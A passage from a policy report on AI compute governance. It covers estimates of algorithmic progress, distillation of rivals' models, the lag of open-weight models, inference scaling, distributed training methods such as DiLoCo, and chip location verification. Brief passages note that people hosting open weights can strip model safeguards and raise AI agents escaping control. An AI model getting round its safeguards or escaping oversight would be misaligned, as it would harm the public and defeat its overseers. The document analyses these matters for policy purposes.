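*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also explains why the estimate of 6 is fragile. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated k from only 12 models, all in Meta's Llama families. If extra compute generally increases ability less than it did in those models, better methods must account for more of the improvement. When the researchers tried a more direct calculation, similar to MIRI's, they got estimates from 2× to 400× per year, with a median of about 10×, and judged the calculation unreliable.

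MIRI's own results vary just as much, from about 2 times a year at one level of ability to about 30,000 at another. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who worked on the *Rosetta Stone* paper, thought this suggested the method was unreliable. He suspected that two inefficient early models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. When MIRI's author reran the analysis without them, the average fell from 57 to 44 times a year and the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted this but added that developers may have tuned newer models to the tests. He agreed that 3 times a year is too low for catching up, and he forecast a fall of about 13 times in a year for one level of ability. MIRI's author expected about 20, with an 80 per cent chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

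The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The figure of 3 covers only improvements in pre-training. The figures of 16 and 60 also include better fine-tuning and gains from distillation, where followers learn from the leaders' models, so adding a further allowance for distillation would count it twice. Both figures exclude the extra compute that newer models use to answer questions. One estimate based on the cost of running models is much lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a fall of about 3.2 times a year in the price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on a science test, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

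The estimated halving time also depends on the ability level chosen. In image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives a halving time of 7.7 months for 60 per cent accuracy, but less than one month for 88 per cent, close to the best result at the time. Estimates for new abilities are the least certain because they rest on few models over a short period. But if costs do fall fastest just after an ability appears, governments have less time to react than the long-run average suggests.

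### Whether small developers gain as much

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested where the gains came from. The researchers removed improvements one at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute, and together they saved less than nine-tenths.

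The large exception was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. Its advantage grew with the size of the project. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the training budgets of 2023 and estimated that switching to the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. They estimated that all progress from 2012 to 2023 cut it by a factor of 3,360, or 2.1 per year. For a tiny project of 10^16 FLOP, the total reduction over the same period might be only about 20-fold.

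Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had 29 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate far, and a small error in the trend would change the totals a lot. They also tested no methods from after 2023, and they did not test better training data, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests may account for most of the recent gains.

If the finding holds, a cap on training compute would stop the largest projects and also slow the search for better methods, because some of the best methods show their value only in large projects. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress so far has favoured large projects, but adds that developers limited to a fixed amount of compute might get better at using small training runs, as university researchers already do. A government could therefore expect a cap to slow algorithmic progress but not stop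 it.

"Small" can also still mean hundreds of chips. The Alibaba model that caught up with its predecessor took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which would occupy some 750 H100s for a month. The new American rental limit begins at almost exactly that cluster size. Companies with a few hundred chips have gained a great deal from recent methods, though amateurs may have gained little.

### Three years of falling costs

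Suppose that building a model with some dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today. At the chip speed and efficiency used earlier, that would take about 96,000 H100s for 30 days. The table shows what the same ability would need three years later.

| Fall in compute each year | Basis of the estimate | Compute needed after three years (FLOP) | H100s for a 30-day project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | Experiments on small models, pre-training only | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10,400 |
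| 3 times | Text prediction, pre-training only | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3,600 |
| 6 times | Performance on many tests | 4.6 × 10^23 | 450 |
| 16 times | Catching up, median level | 2.4 × 10^22 | 24 |

At 60 times a year, a single H100 could do the job in about two weeks. MIRI measured that rate over only about two years, so this result is more a reason to doubt that the rate can last than a forecast.

How long a law stays useful depends on which rate is right. The compute needed for the ability would drop below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 25 months if it falls 3-fold a year, 15 months if it falls 6-fold and 10 months if it falls 16-fold. At the 6-fold rate, a company could build the model after three years with fewer chips than the American rental limit allows. A regulator guarding against a known danger should plan with the catch-up estimates, because the people it worries about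 will mostly be reproducing abilities that others developed first. It should also write the review date into the law, because a threshold that Parliament or Congress reviews every five years could stop being useful before the first review.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers how this would affect a treaty that bans training above a compute threshold. The parties would have to keep lowering the threshold and monitoring smaller clusters, and compute controls would stop working if one consumer graphics chip were ever enough. Barnett, who works at MIRI, concludes that a ban lasting more than a few months would also need to limit some AI research. He acknowledges that these limits would be hard to enforce, since inspectors would have to keep track of researchers and interview them about their work, and that enforcement would be far less useful if AI systems could do the research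 themselves. Restricting research is also much more intrusive than counting chips. A government unwilling to do it should assume that any limit on compute is temporary.

### Who gets a capability first

Falling costs help everyone, including the leading companies. Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish an "access effect", in which more people can afford a given level of performance each year, from a "performance effect", in which a given budget buys better performance each year. When methods improve, a university may be able to build last year's best model, but the richest company can use the same methods to build a better one.

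The richest developers are therefore likely to encounter new dangerous capabilities first, so a regulator that monitors a few of them can learn about most new dangers before they are widespread. This is the best argument for rules aimed at the frontier, and it holds even if compute is only a rough guide to danger. Specialised biological models are an exception.

A leading developer's head start depends on its compute advantage and on how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls. If the leader used R times as much compute as a follower has, and the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, the follower catches up after ln(R)/ln(g) years. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute would catch up in about 4.2 years if the compute needed falls 3-fold each year, 2.6 years if it falls 6-fold, and 1.7 years if it falls 16-fold. Cheaper chips or a larger budget would let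 the follower catch up sooner.

By the time a dangerous capability spreads, the leading developer will have a more capable model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest models has grown about 5 times a year, much faster than most organisations can raise their budgets. But a better model protects people only if defenders can use it to block attacks made with weaker ones. In cybersecurity, they often can, by finding and repairing weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Pilz and colleagues warn that in biology, even a very capable model may not find a cure for a biological agent that a weaker model helped to design.

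### Learning from a rival's model

Distillation helps developers who are behind catch up sooner. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely distill their own models to make small, cheap versions. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the terms of service.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns". MeriTalk lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that these companies have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*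 (2026) reports that the agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

These are one government's accusations against its rival's companies, but they are specific. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. In a passage that CyberScoop quotes, the agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1 per cent of that, so distillation on this scale can't have replaced pre-training. It more likely improved models that the companies had already trained, by giving them good examples of reasoning and programming. The companies would still have needed thousands of chips, so distillation weakens chip controls without making them pointless.

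The White House had made a similar accusation in April. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the copies do not match the originals' full abilities but that their makers can leave out the safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A slightly weaker model without safeguards may pose a greater catastrophic risk than a stronger one with them. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the government's plan would worry Chinese laboratories much.

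Developers can ban suspicious accounts, but the April memo describes the use of proxy accounts to avoid detection, and a single distillation request can look like any other question. A more reliable defence is to limit who can use the strongest model in the first place. Nobody can distil a model they cannot query, so a developer that offers a new model only to vetted customers delays imitation as well as misuse. One commenter on MIRI's post drew a hopeful conclusion from this. If cheap models depend on distillation, somebody has to build the expensive model first, and rapid catching up is then less alarming, because regulators can act on the expensive model. (Stealing its weights would give a rival the whole model at once, without any questions.)

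### How far behind open-weight models are

Once a model's weights are published, others can use its capabilities for only the cost of running it. Barnett estimates that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI put the lag at about four months in May 2026. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests models, tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 in April and found it about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

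These figures cover different models and tests, so they don't contradict each other. They could understate the lag if developers of open models tune them to well-known tests. They also compare released models, and the leading companies use new models internally for months before release, so the time between an ability first existing and its open release is longer than the published lag. But a lag of four to eight months is far shorter than the years a small developer would need to train an equivalent model, so open release currently does more than falling training costs to determine how soon a new ability reaches people with little money.

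The lag is also short for dangerous skills. CAISI found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack. It outperformed Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks in June.

Z.ai announced the next version, GLM-5.3, in August. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports the company's claim that the model's scores for finding software vulnerabilities rival those of leading American models. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, so the improvement did not require new pre-training, and a regulator watching only for another very large training run would have missed it.

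### Whether to restrict open release

The first argument for restricting the release of model weights is that nobody can recall them once published or rely on the model's refusals. NIST (2026) found that GLM-5.2 might resist prompt-based manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, but warned that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust.

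But open weights also let outside researchers examine a model closely, which makes it easier to find faults its developer missed. Small companies and hospitals can run an open model on their own machines without sending private data to a supplier, and security teams can use one to search their own software for weaknesses. A restriction in one country also binds only that country's developers. The models CAISI tested here all come from Chinese companies, so an American ban would have left them available while removing American alternatives.

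Much of the disagreement depends on which models are already public. If an equally capable model is available for download, publishing another adds little danger, and a ban would deprive researchers and businesses of a useful tool for almost no gain in safety. But the first open model with a dangerous ability changes what an attacker can do. A sensible rule would delay a model's release only if, with its safeguards removed, it adds a serious ability that the best public model lacks. Such a rule needs good tests. If testers compared each model only with the previous release, danger could grow in small steps, so they should also check it against a fixed list of things no public model should be able to do.

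A developer can also limit or delay the release of a model's weights. Pilz and colleagues suggest giving the weights only to responsible researchers, through controlled access. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for cyber work. It adds that both sides of the debate can cite the episode, because Z.ai evidently thought the danger serious enough to justify a delay, but also showed that a developer of open models can take precautions. Two weeks is short, though. An organisation that takes 30 days to install a security update would still be exposed when the weights came out, even if the testers had found every weakness on the first day.

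### What to do with the time

Limiting the development or release of frontier models mostly delays the spread of dangerous abilities. A government currently has perhaps four to eight months between when a dangerous ability publicly appears in a closed model and when it appears in an open one. It would have somewhat more time if developers reported what they found in internal tests.

Early reports of dangerous AI abilities would give governments time to prepare before those abilities spread. Pilz and colleagues want leading developers to test for such abilities, estimate how soon others could reproduce them, and share the results with governments. A useful report would include how much compute the training used and whether the ability came from pre-training or from later fine-tuning, which others can copy sooner and more cheaply. Officials could then estimate the date by which they should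 assume that anyone can have the ability, and plan backwards from it.

For cyberattacks, a few months is enough time to give defenders early access to the model and repair some of the weakest systems. The money has to be available beforehand, because a budget approved after the capability is discovered may not be available until after the open model is released.

A few months is too short to prepare for biological attacks. The White House policy on screening DNA orders came out more than a year late and has yet to take full effect, and building vaccine factories and hospital capacity takes even longer. A government has to start this work while the capability is still a forecast, before a developer reports that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Any delay at the frontier should then be used as extra time to continue that work.

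Some abilities may favour attackers so strongly that no defence could be ready in time. Pilz and colleagues argue that governments should prepare ways to restrict development and release in advance for these abilities. In practice, this means a law that lets a regulator stop the publication of a particular model for a limited period, with a clear test and a right of appeal. The regulator would have to be able to act within days, since a single copy on a public server would make the order useless.

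## Inference-time computing and distributed training

Most rules about compute assume that a company trains a model once, in one building, and then releases it. But developers now get much of a model's ability from work done after pre-training, and they can split a training run among distant sites.

### Where the compute goes

After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a very large number of problems, software scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the best ones. The model learns to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Users can often get better answers from such a model by paying for more computation. Researchers call this inference scaling.

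Leading developers rarely publish how they divide their compute. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that turning V3 into its reasoning model R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, or 5 per cent of the chip-hours used to train V3. Reinforcement learning was also a small part of the training compute for OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). By July 2025 the share had grown, at least at xAI, whose launch presentation for Grok 4 showed reinforcement learning using about as much compute as pre-training.

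Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $2 billion on inference, which means running models for users. Most of the rest went to research and experiments, and only a minority went to the final training of released models. The shares for 2026 could be very different, so a regulator who wants to know them will have to ask the companies.

### If developers spend the extra compute on answers

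*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, by Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines what inference scaling means for regulation. Ord wrote it in early 2025, when employees of leading companies were privately reporting disappointing gains from larger pre-training runs. The effects depend on whether developers use the extra compute to answer users or to build the next model.

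Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times as much inference compute improves performance about as much as five times as much pre-training compute (10^0.7). By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with about 10^26.8 FLOP. Its training compute would be well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but it would perform like a model above California's threshold. The research behind the rule is consistent with exponents from 0.5 to 1, so the equivalent training compute could be from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP. Many methods of using extra inference compute stop improving performance long before a 10,000-fold increase.

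Extra inference compute helps most on long tasks whose solutions software can check, such as programming and, as AISI's cyber tests suggest, exploiting software flaws. A regulator who tests a model should therefore give it at least as much inference compute as a well-funded attacker could afford.

Adding inference compute to the legal threshold would not work well, because the total would depend on how each customer uses the model. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models that have had the training needed to benefit from long reasoning. Most leading language models now have such training, so this would in effect lower the threshold for nearly everyone and increase the regulator's workload.

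Some of the effects Ord describes would make regulation easier. A developer that finishes training a model can use the same chips to run copies of it, perhaps millions at once. If each copy needs 100 times as much compute, the developer can run only 1 per cent as many, and the model's immediate effect on the world is smaller. The first systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people, which would give researchers and governments time to study them. Stolen or published weights would also be worth less, because whoever holds them would have to pay for inference.

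This last effect offers little protection against a small group planning one attack. Running Llama 3.1 405B takes about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a billion tokens of reasoning would take 8 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 0.002 per cent of the compute that trained the model. High running costs do more to limit someone who wants thousands of copies attacking different networks at once.

### How long the added cost lasts

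In a later essay, Ord argued that inference costs would remain a burden because users pay them each time they use a model, whereas a developer pays for training once. He also thought reinforcement learning gave poor returns. In OpenAI's chart for o1, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20 to 80 per cent, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. Because each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute gave about half the gain, it would take 10,000 times as much to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute.

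Epoch AI replied that the chart has few data points and no numbers on its compute axis, and that reinforcement learning methods have probably improved a lot since. Its stronger objection is that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 per cent of a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, but that is still a rate of about fivefold a year.

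An ability that costs 100 times too much for most attackers today would become affordable to them in two to three years if its cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The trend may slow, because very small models may never be good at general tasks, and models distilled from larger ones tend to do better on tests than in real work. The newest abilities could also become more expensive while older ones get cheaper. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* forecasts that a chip shortage will push up the price of frontier models.

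Rising bills are also a poor measure of inference scaling, because they can rise simply when models take on larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from spending more on the same task. A model that works for a day on a programming project uses more compute than one that fixes a single line, just as a person would need more hours. Redwood Research also estimates that frontier models cost roughly 3 per cent as much as people on tasks of the length the models complete half the time. Ord hoped for a period when capable systems would cost more than people, but on those tasks, at least, it has not arrived.

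### If developers spend it on the next model

A developer can also use inference to produce training data. The developer lets a model work for a long time on many problems, keeps the solutions that pass a check, and trains the next model on them. The new model can then produce better solutions, and the developer can repeat the process.

Ord's essay uses DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, to show how far such a cycle can go. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search program used the suggestions to look many moves ahead. Together they played much better than the network alone. After 25,000 games, DeepMind trained the network to predict the results of the search, so that it played better without searching, and then repeated the cycle. Within 72 hours the program could win by 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, the network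 without search was about as good as a human professional, and with search it was far better than any human.

Unlike Go, most useful work has no fixed rules or clear winner. Ord says it is not at all clear that the method would work as well for language models. It might stall quickly, or succeed only in fields such as mathematics and programming. But if it did work, a company's best internal model could improve a great deal without anyone outside the company knowing.

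Training thresholds are a poor safeguard here, because the EU's total leaves out the compute that trained the model generating the data. Suppose a developer trains a new model from scratch in each of ten cycles, using 5 × 10^24 FLOP each time, including the compute to generate the data. The project uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP in total, yet no single model reaches the 10^25 threshold. Ord also points out that the EU's duties depend on deployment in the EU. The Commission has since called for earlier notice, but a company that keeps a model for its own use outside Europe may never have to give it.

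### How separate sites train one model

Pre-training has been hard to divide because the chips have to share small changes to the weights several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 this way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years, because each of its 235,000 updates would take eight days to send and receive.

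Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described a method that needs far fewer exchanges:

1. Each site starts with an identical copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. It trains its copy separately for a fixed number of steps, H, using the fast connections inside the site.
3. It calculates how far each weight has moved since the last exchange, and shares only these differences.
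4. The sites average the differences and use the average to update a common model.
5. Every site replaces its copy with the common model and starts again.

For M sites, the average difference is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

where θ_old is the common model at the last exchange and θ_m is the copy that site m has trained since. If a weight starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94, Δ is 0.08, and simple averaging would set the weight to 0.92. DiLoCo also continues part of the movement from earlier rounds, which gives better models than simple averaging.

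Douillard and colleagues matched the results of ordinary training with eight groups of chips while communicating 500 times less. Communication would still take about ten years in Epoch AI's example, so later methods also shrink the messages. A site can send each number at lower precision, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for later rounds. It can also send the model in pieces and keep training during the transfer.

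In the original method, every site still has to wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that avoids this wait. A central computer merges updates from whichever sites are ready, after allowing a short time for others to report, and gives more weight to updates from sites that have processed more text. A site that breaks down can rejoin later. Models of up to 9 billion parameters trained this way did about as well on tests as conventionally trained ones. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, the system did useful work for 88 per cent of the available time, compared with 58 per cent for a conventional system that could drop broken chips.

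Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across real data centres in four regions of the United States. The links between them ran at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing internet connections between data centres can provide. These are Google's own results, and a 12-billion-parameter model is small, so they don't show that the method works equally well for frontier models.

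### The largest runs over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from communities that pool computers over the internet. The internet projects have attracted more attention, but they remain small. The table lists three, with compute calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Run | Chips | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Time spent computing |
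|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Up to 112 H100s | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 82% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | About 160 B200s | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 94.5% |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 48 A100s | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 82% |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these by compute. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, alternated between training separately for 20 minutes and exchanging updates for about 70 seconds. Each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, at two bits each, which made the messages 146 times smaller. Anyone with the hardware could join, and at least 70 participants did. A program tested their updates on samples of text, chose which to use, and penalised suspected copying.

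Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on a general-knowledge test, against 65.6 per cent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, but it did worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. *ImportAI 449* (2026) calls Covenant-72B "a bit old fashioned in 2026". Training it took about a thousandth of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, and about a twentieth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

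Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but its developer stopped training it after two days to save money, so it is a test of the system rather than a finished model. Cruz explains in *Orion-100B* that each machine held only a slice of the model and passed its intermediate results to the next. A participant needed just one chip, whereas Covenant-72B required eight of the most expensive chips. The developer says Orion trained at about 65 per cent of the speed the same chips would reach in one place.

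Distributed training loses time to communication, and the model also learns a little less from each exchange than it would from ordinary training. Using measurements from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute. If the loss kept growing at that rate, a run over 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a centralised one. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because Google's results suggest that the loss shrinks as models get larger.

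The compute used by projects that train models over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. If both trends held, these projects would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that they can gather enough chips this decade. The largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. A network of that size could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is far below frontier training runs but twice the EU threshold.

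Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute. Computers in different places can each run a recent copy of the model, attempt problems, and send their attempts to a central cluster that updates the weights. The copies can be a few updates out of date without much harm. More than 800 machines contributed to INTELLECT-2, the largest such project Epoch AI found. The machines making attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. As developers rely more on reinforcement learning, they have less need for a single giant site.

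### Companies with several large sites

For frontier models, companies that own many data centres matter more than volunteers. These companies can lay their own optical fibre and exchange results after every training step, so they don't need DiLoCo. Google spread the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, and Nvidia has tested training between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

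Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a much larger case, in which 4,800 kilometres of fibre connect 23 data centres built beside existing American power plants. The data centres would draw 10 gigawatts in total and could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days, or 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Each training step would take about five seconds of computing, and exchanging the results would add less than a quarter of a second. The fibre network would lengthen training by at most 5 per cent and add less than 1 per cent to construction costs.

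Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer training on a single campus while they can get enough power there, because separate sites need more permits and more complicated software. But a government could not count on local power shortages to limit the size of training runs.

### Rules that lose force

Distributed training most weakens rules that apply to one site at a time. Ansari notes that the revoked US order's rule for clusters above 10^20 operations per second applied only if their networking also exceeded 100 gigabits per second. Four sites at 9 × 10^19 operations per second each would all have been exempt, despite having 3.6 times the limit together. Google's links between regions were also at least 20 times slower than the order's networking threshold. A rule should instead add up the computing power of all the sites one company can use for the same project, as the new American rental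 limit does for linked data centres. It should include sites joined by ordinary internet connections.

Distributed training also makes searching for large buildings less reliable, because a developer could divide 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of about 5 megawatts each, half the smallest size that satellites can reliably find. Software that recognises AI training from a data centre's power and network use has been 95 per cent accurate when operators cooperate, according to Ansari, but is less accurate when a developer splits training among several providers.

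Limits on the speed of connections between chips become less effective for a similar reason. DiLoCo needs fast connections inside each site, so a limit would still slow most developers. But Orion's chips exchanged data at around one gigabit per second, thousands of times slower than the limit in the 2022 export rule, and lost only about a third of their speed. The loss might be greater at larger scale. A government should treat such a limit as a way to raise costs, and rely on limits on processing power to do more than that.

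Thresholds for a model's total training compute still apply wherever the chips are, but the law has to make someone responsible for the total. Covenant-72B had a company behind it, a program that selected the updates, and a commercial storage service that held them, so a regulator would have known whom to contact. For projects with less central control, a legislature could assign this responsibility to whoever coordinates the training or runs the software that merges the updates.

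### What to watch instead

A count of all AI chips is more useful when developers can spread their work across sites, because it includes every chip wherever it is and whether it is used for pre-training, reinforcement learning or inference. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest data centres each held less than 2 per cent of the world's AI compute, so a regulator who watched only the largest would miss most of it. Dividing a project to hide it may also require more chips. At Epoch AI's rate of loss, spreading a run over 100 sites would take about 2.5 times the compute. The count has to include older chips, because Google's method can combine different generations in one run.

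Large inference fleets deserve separate attention, because a chip count doesn't show what the chips are doing. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. The number of agents one company can run affects how much research it could automate, and how much damage the agents could do if they escaped control or someone misused them. A government could require the largest operators to report their total inference capacity, how much of it they use themselves, and roughly how many agents run at once. These totals would reveal little about individual customers. Several operators would have to report, because inference is even easier than training to spread across sites.

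Developers need to report internal use separately, because observers outside the data centre can't easily tell attempts made for reinforcement learning from answers to customers. Ord wants developers to disclose what their best models can do now and their immediate plans for more capable ones. California's summaries of risk from internal use are a start, but a law could also require an update whenever a new internal model clearly outperforms the last one reported, even if its training compute is below the threshold. This rule would depend on developers testing their models honestly, but it would cover a model that improves through repeated reinforcement learning and never goes on sale.

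## Governance mechanisms built into AI chips

A count of AI chips becomes outdated when an owner moves some of them, and it doesn't show what the chips are doing. Inspectors can recount the chips, but engineers could also design them to report some of this information. A chip-based mechanism is a function in a chip or its firmware (the basic software that controls it) that reports, proves or limits what the chip does. Researchers call it a hardware-enabled mechanism.

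Most designs build on features that AI chips already have. Nvidia fixes a secret number, called a private key, inside each H100 during manufacture. The chip can sign a message with this key, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm which chip signed it. The chip also starts only with firmware that Nvidia has signed. Cloud companies use these features to assure customers that their programs run on genuine, unaltered hardware. Ansari notes that Nvidia designed these features for data centres that several customers share, not to withstand an owner who takes the chip apart.

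### Checking location by signal delay

A chip's key makes it possible to check roughly where the chip is:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
3. The server confirms the signature and measures how long the reply took.
4. The time gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server 10 milliseconds after the server contacts it, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Slow equipment or an indirect cable can make the chip seem further away than it is, but never nearer.

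Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore, and a server there sends a message to one of them and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds through fibre. Even a direct radio link, whose signals travel about 1.5 times as fast, would need about 13 milliseconds. So if the reply really came from the chip, the chip is not in China. The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a server there would have to get its reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China, and ordinary network equipment can use up much of that time.

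Satellite navigation would be more precise, but its signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, found signal delay the most promising method. Ansari cites an estimate from the same researchers that it would cost less than $1 million over several years, using a few dozen servers. Transformer reports a later, higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the top figure would buy only about 420 chips at $30,000 each.

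Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared signal-delay checks with other ways of verifying where AI chips are (Tavenner 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers). They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only delay checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. Video inspections, mailing chips to an inspector, inventory software, satellite positioning and guessing a chip's position from the networks it connects to were all too insecure. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks in any of them.

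Simulations depend on their assumptions. Feldgoise still wants inspections to follow delay checks, which produce only leads. He expects the checks to make smuggling more expensive but thinks it is impossible to know how much they would deter it.

### What a location check misses

A delay check locates whatever device holds the chip's key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract the key. A computer in Malaysia could then answer the check while the chip was working in China. They propose identifying each chip by physical traits of its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but the tests were too small to show how often two chips among millions would look alike.

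Smugglers can also leave a chip offline, so that it doesn't respond to the check, but a chip that is broken, in storage or waiting for a repair doesn't respond either. If a million exported chips were due for a monthly check and 1 per cent didn't respond for innocent reasons, investigators would have 10,000 false alarms to rule out each month, in addition to any cases of smuggling. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* notes that the US had one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia. Location checks therefore need a budget for staff to follow up the results.

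Even a correct location doesn't reveal who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be used by an American company or by an intermediary with ties to China. The Atlantic Council article, which supports location checks, acknowledges this and recommends that officials also look at company ownership and cloud access. Location checks alone therefore cannot enforce the American limit on renting chips to Chinese companies.

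Tech Policy Press also calls real-time tracking infeasible at scale. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Mike Borza of the chip-design company Synopsys says it could be hard because it might need extra circuits in every chip and a map of nearby wireless transmitters. But export officials only need to know every few weeks which country a chip is in, and a delay check can establish that through the data centre's existing network connection.

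### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

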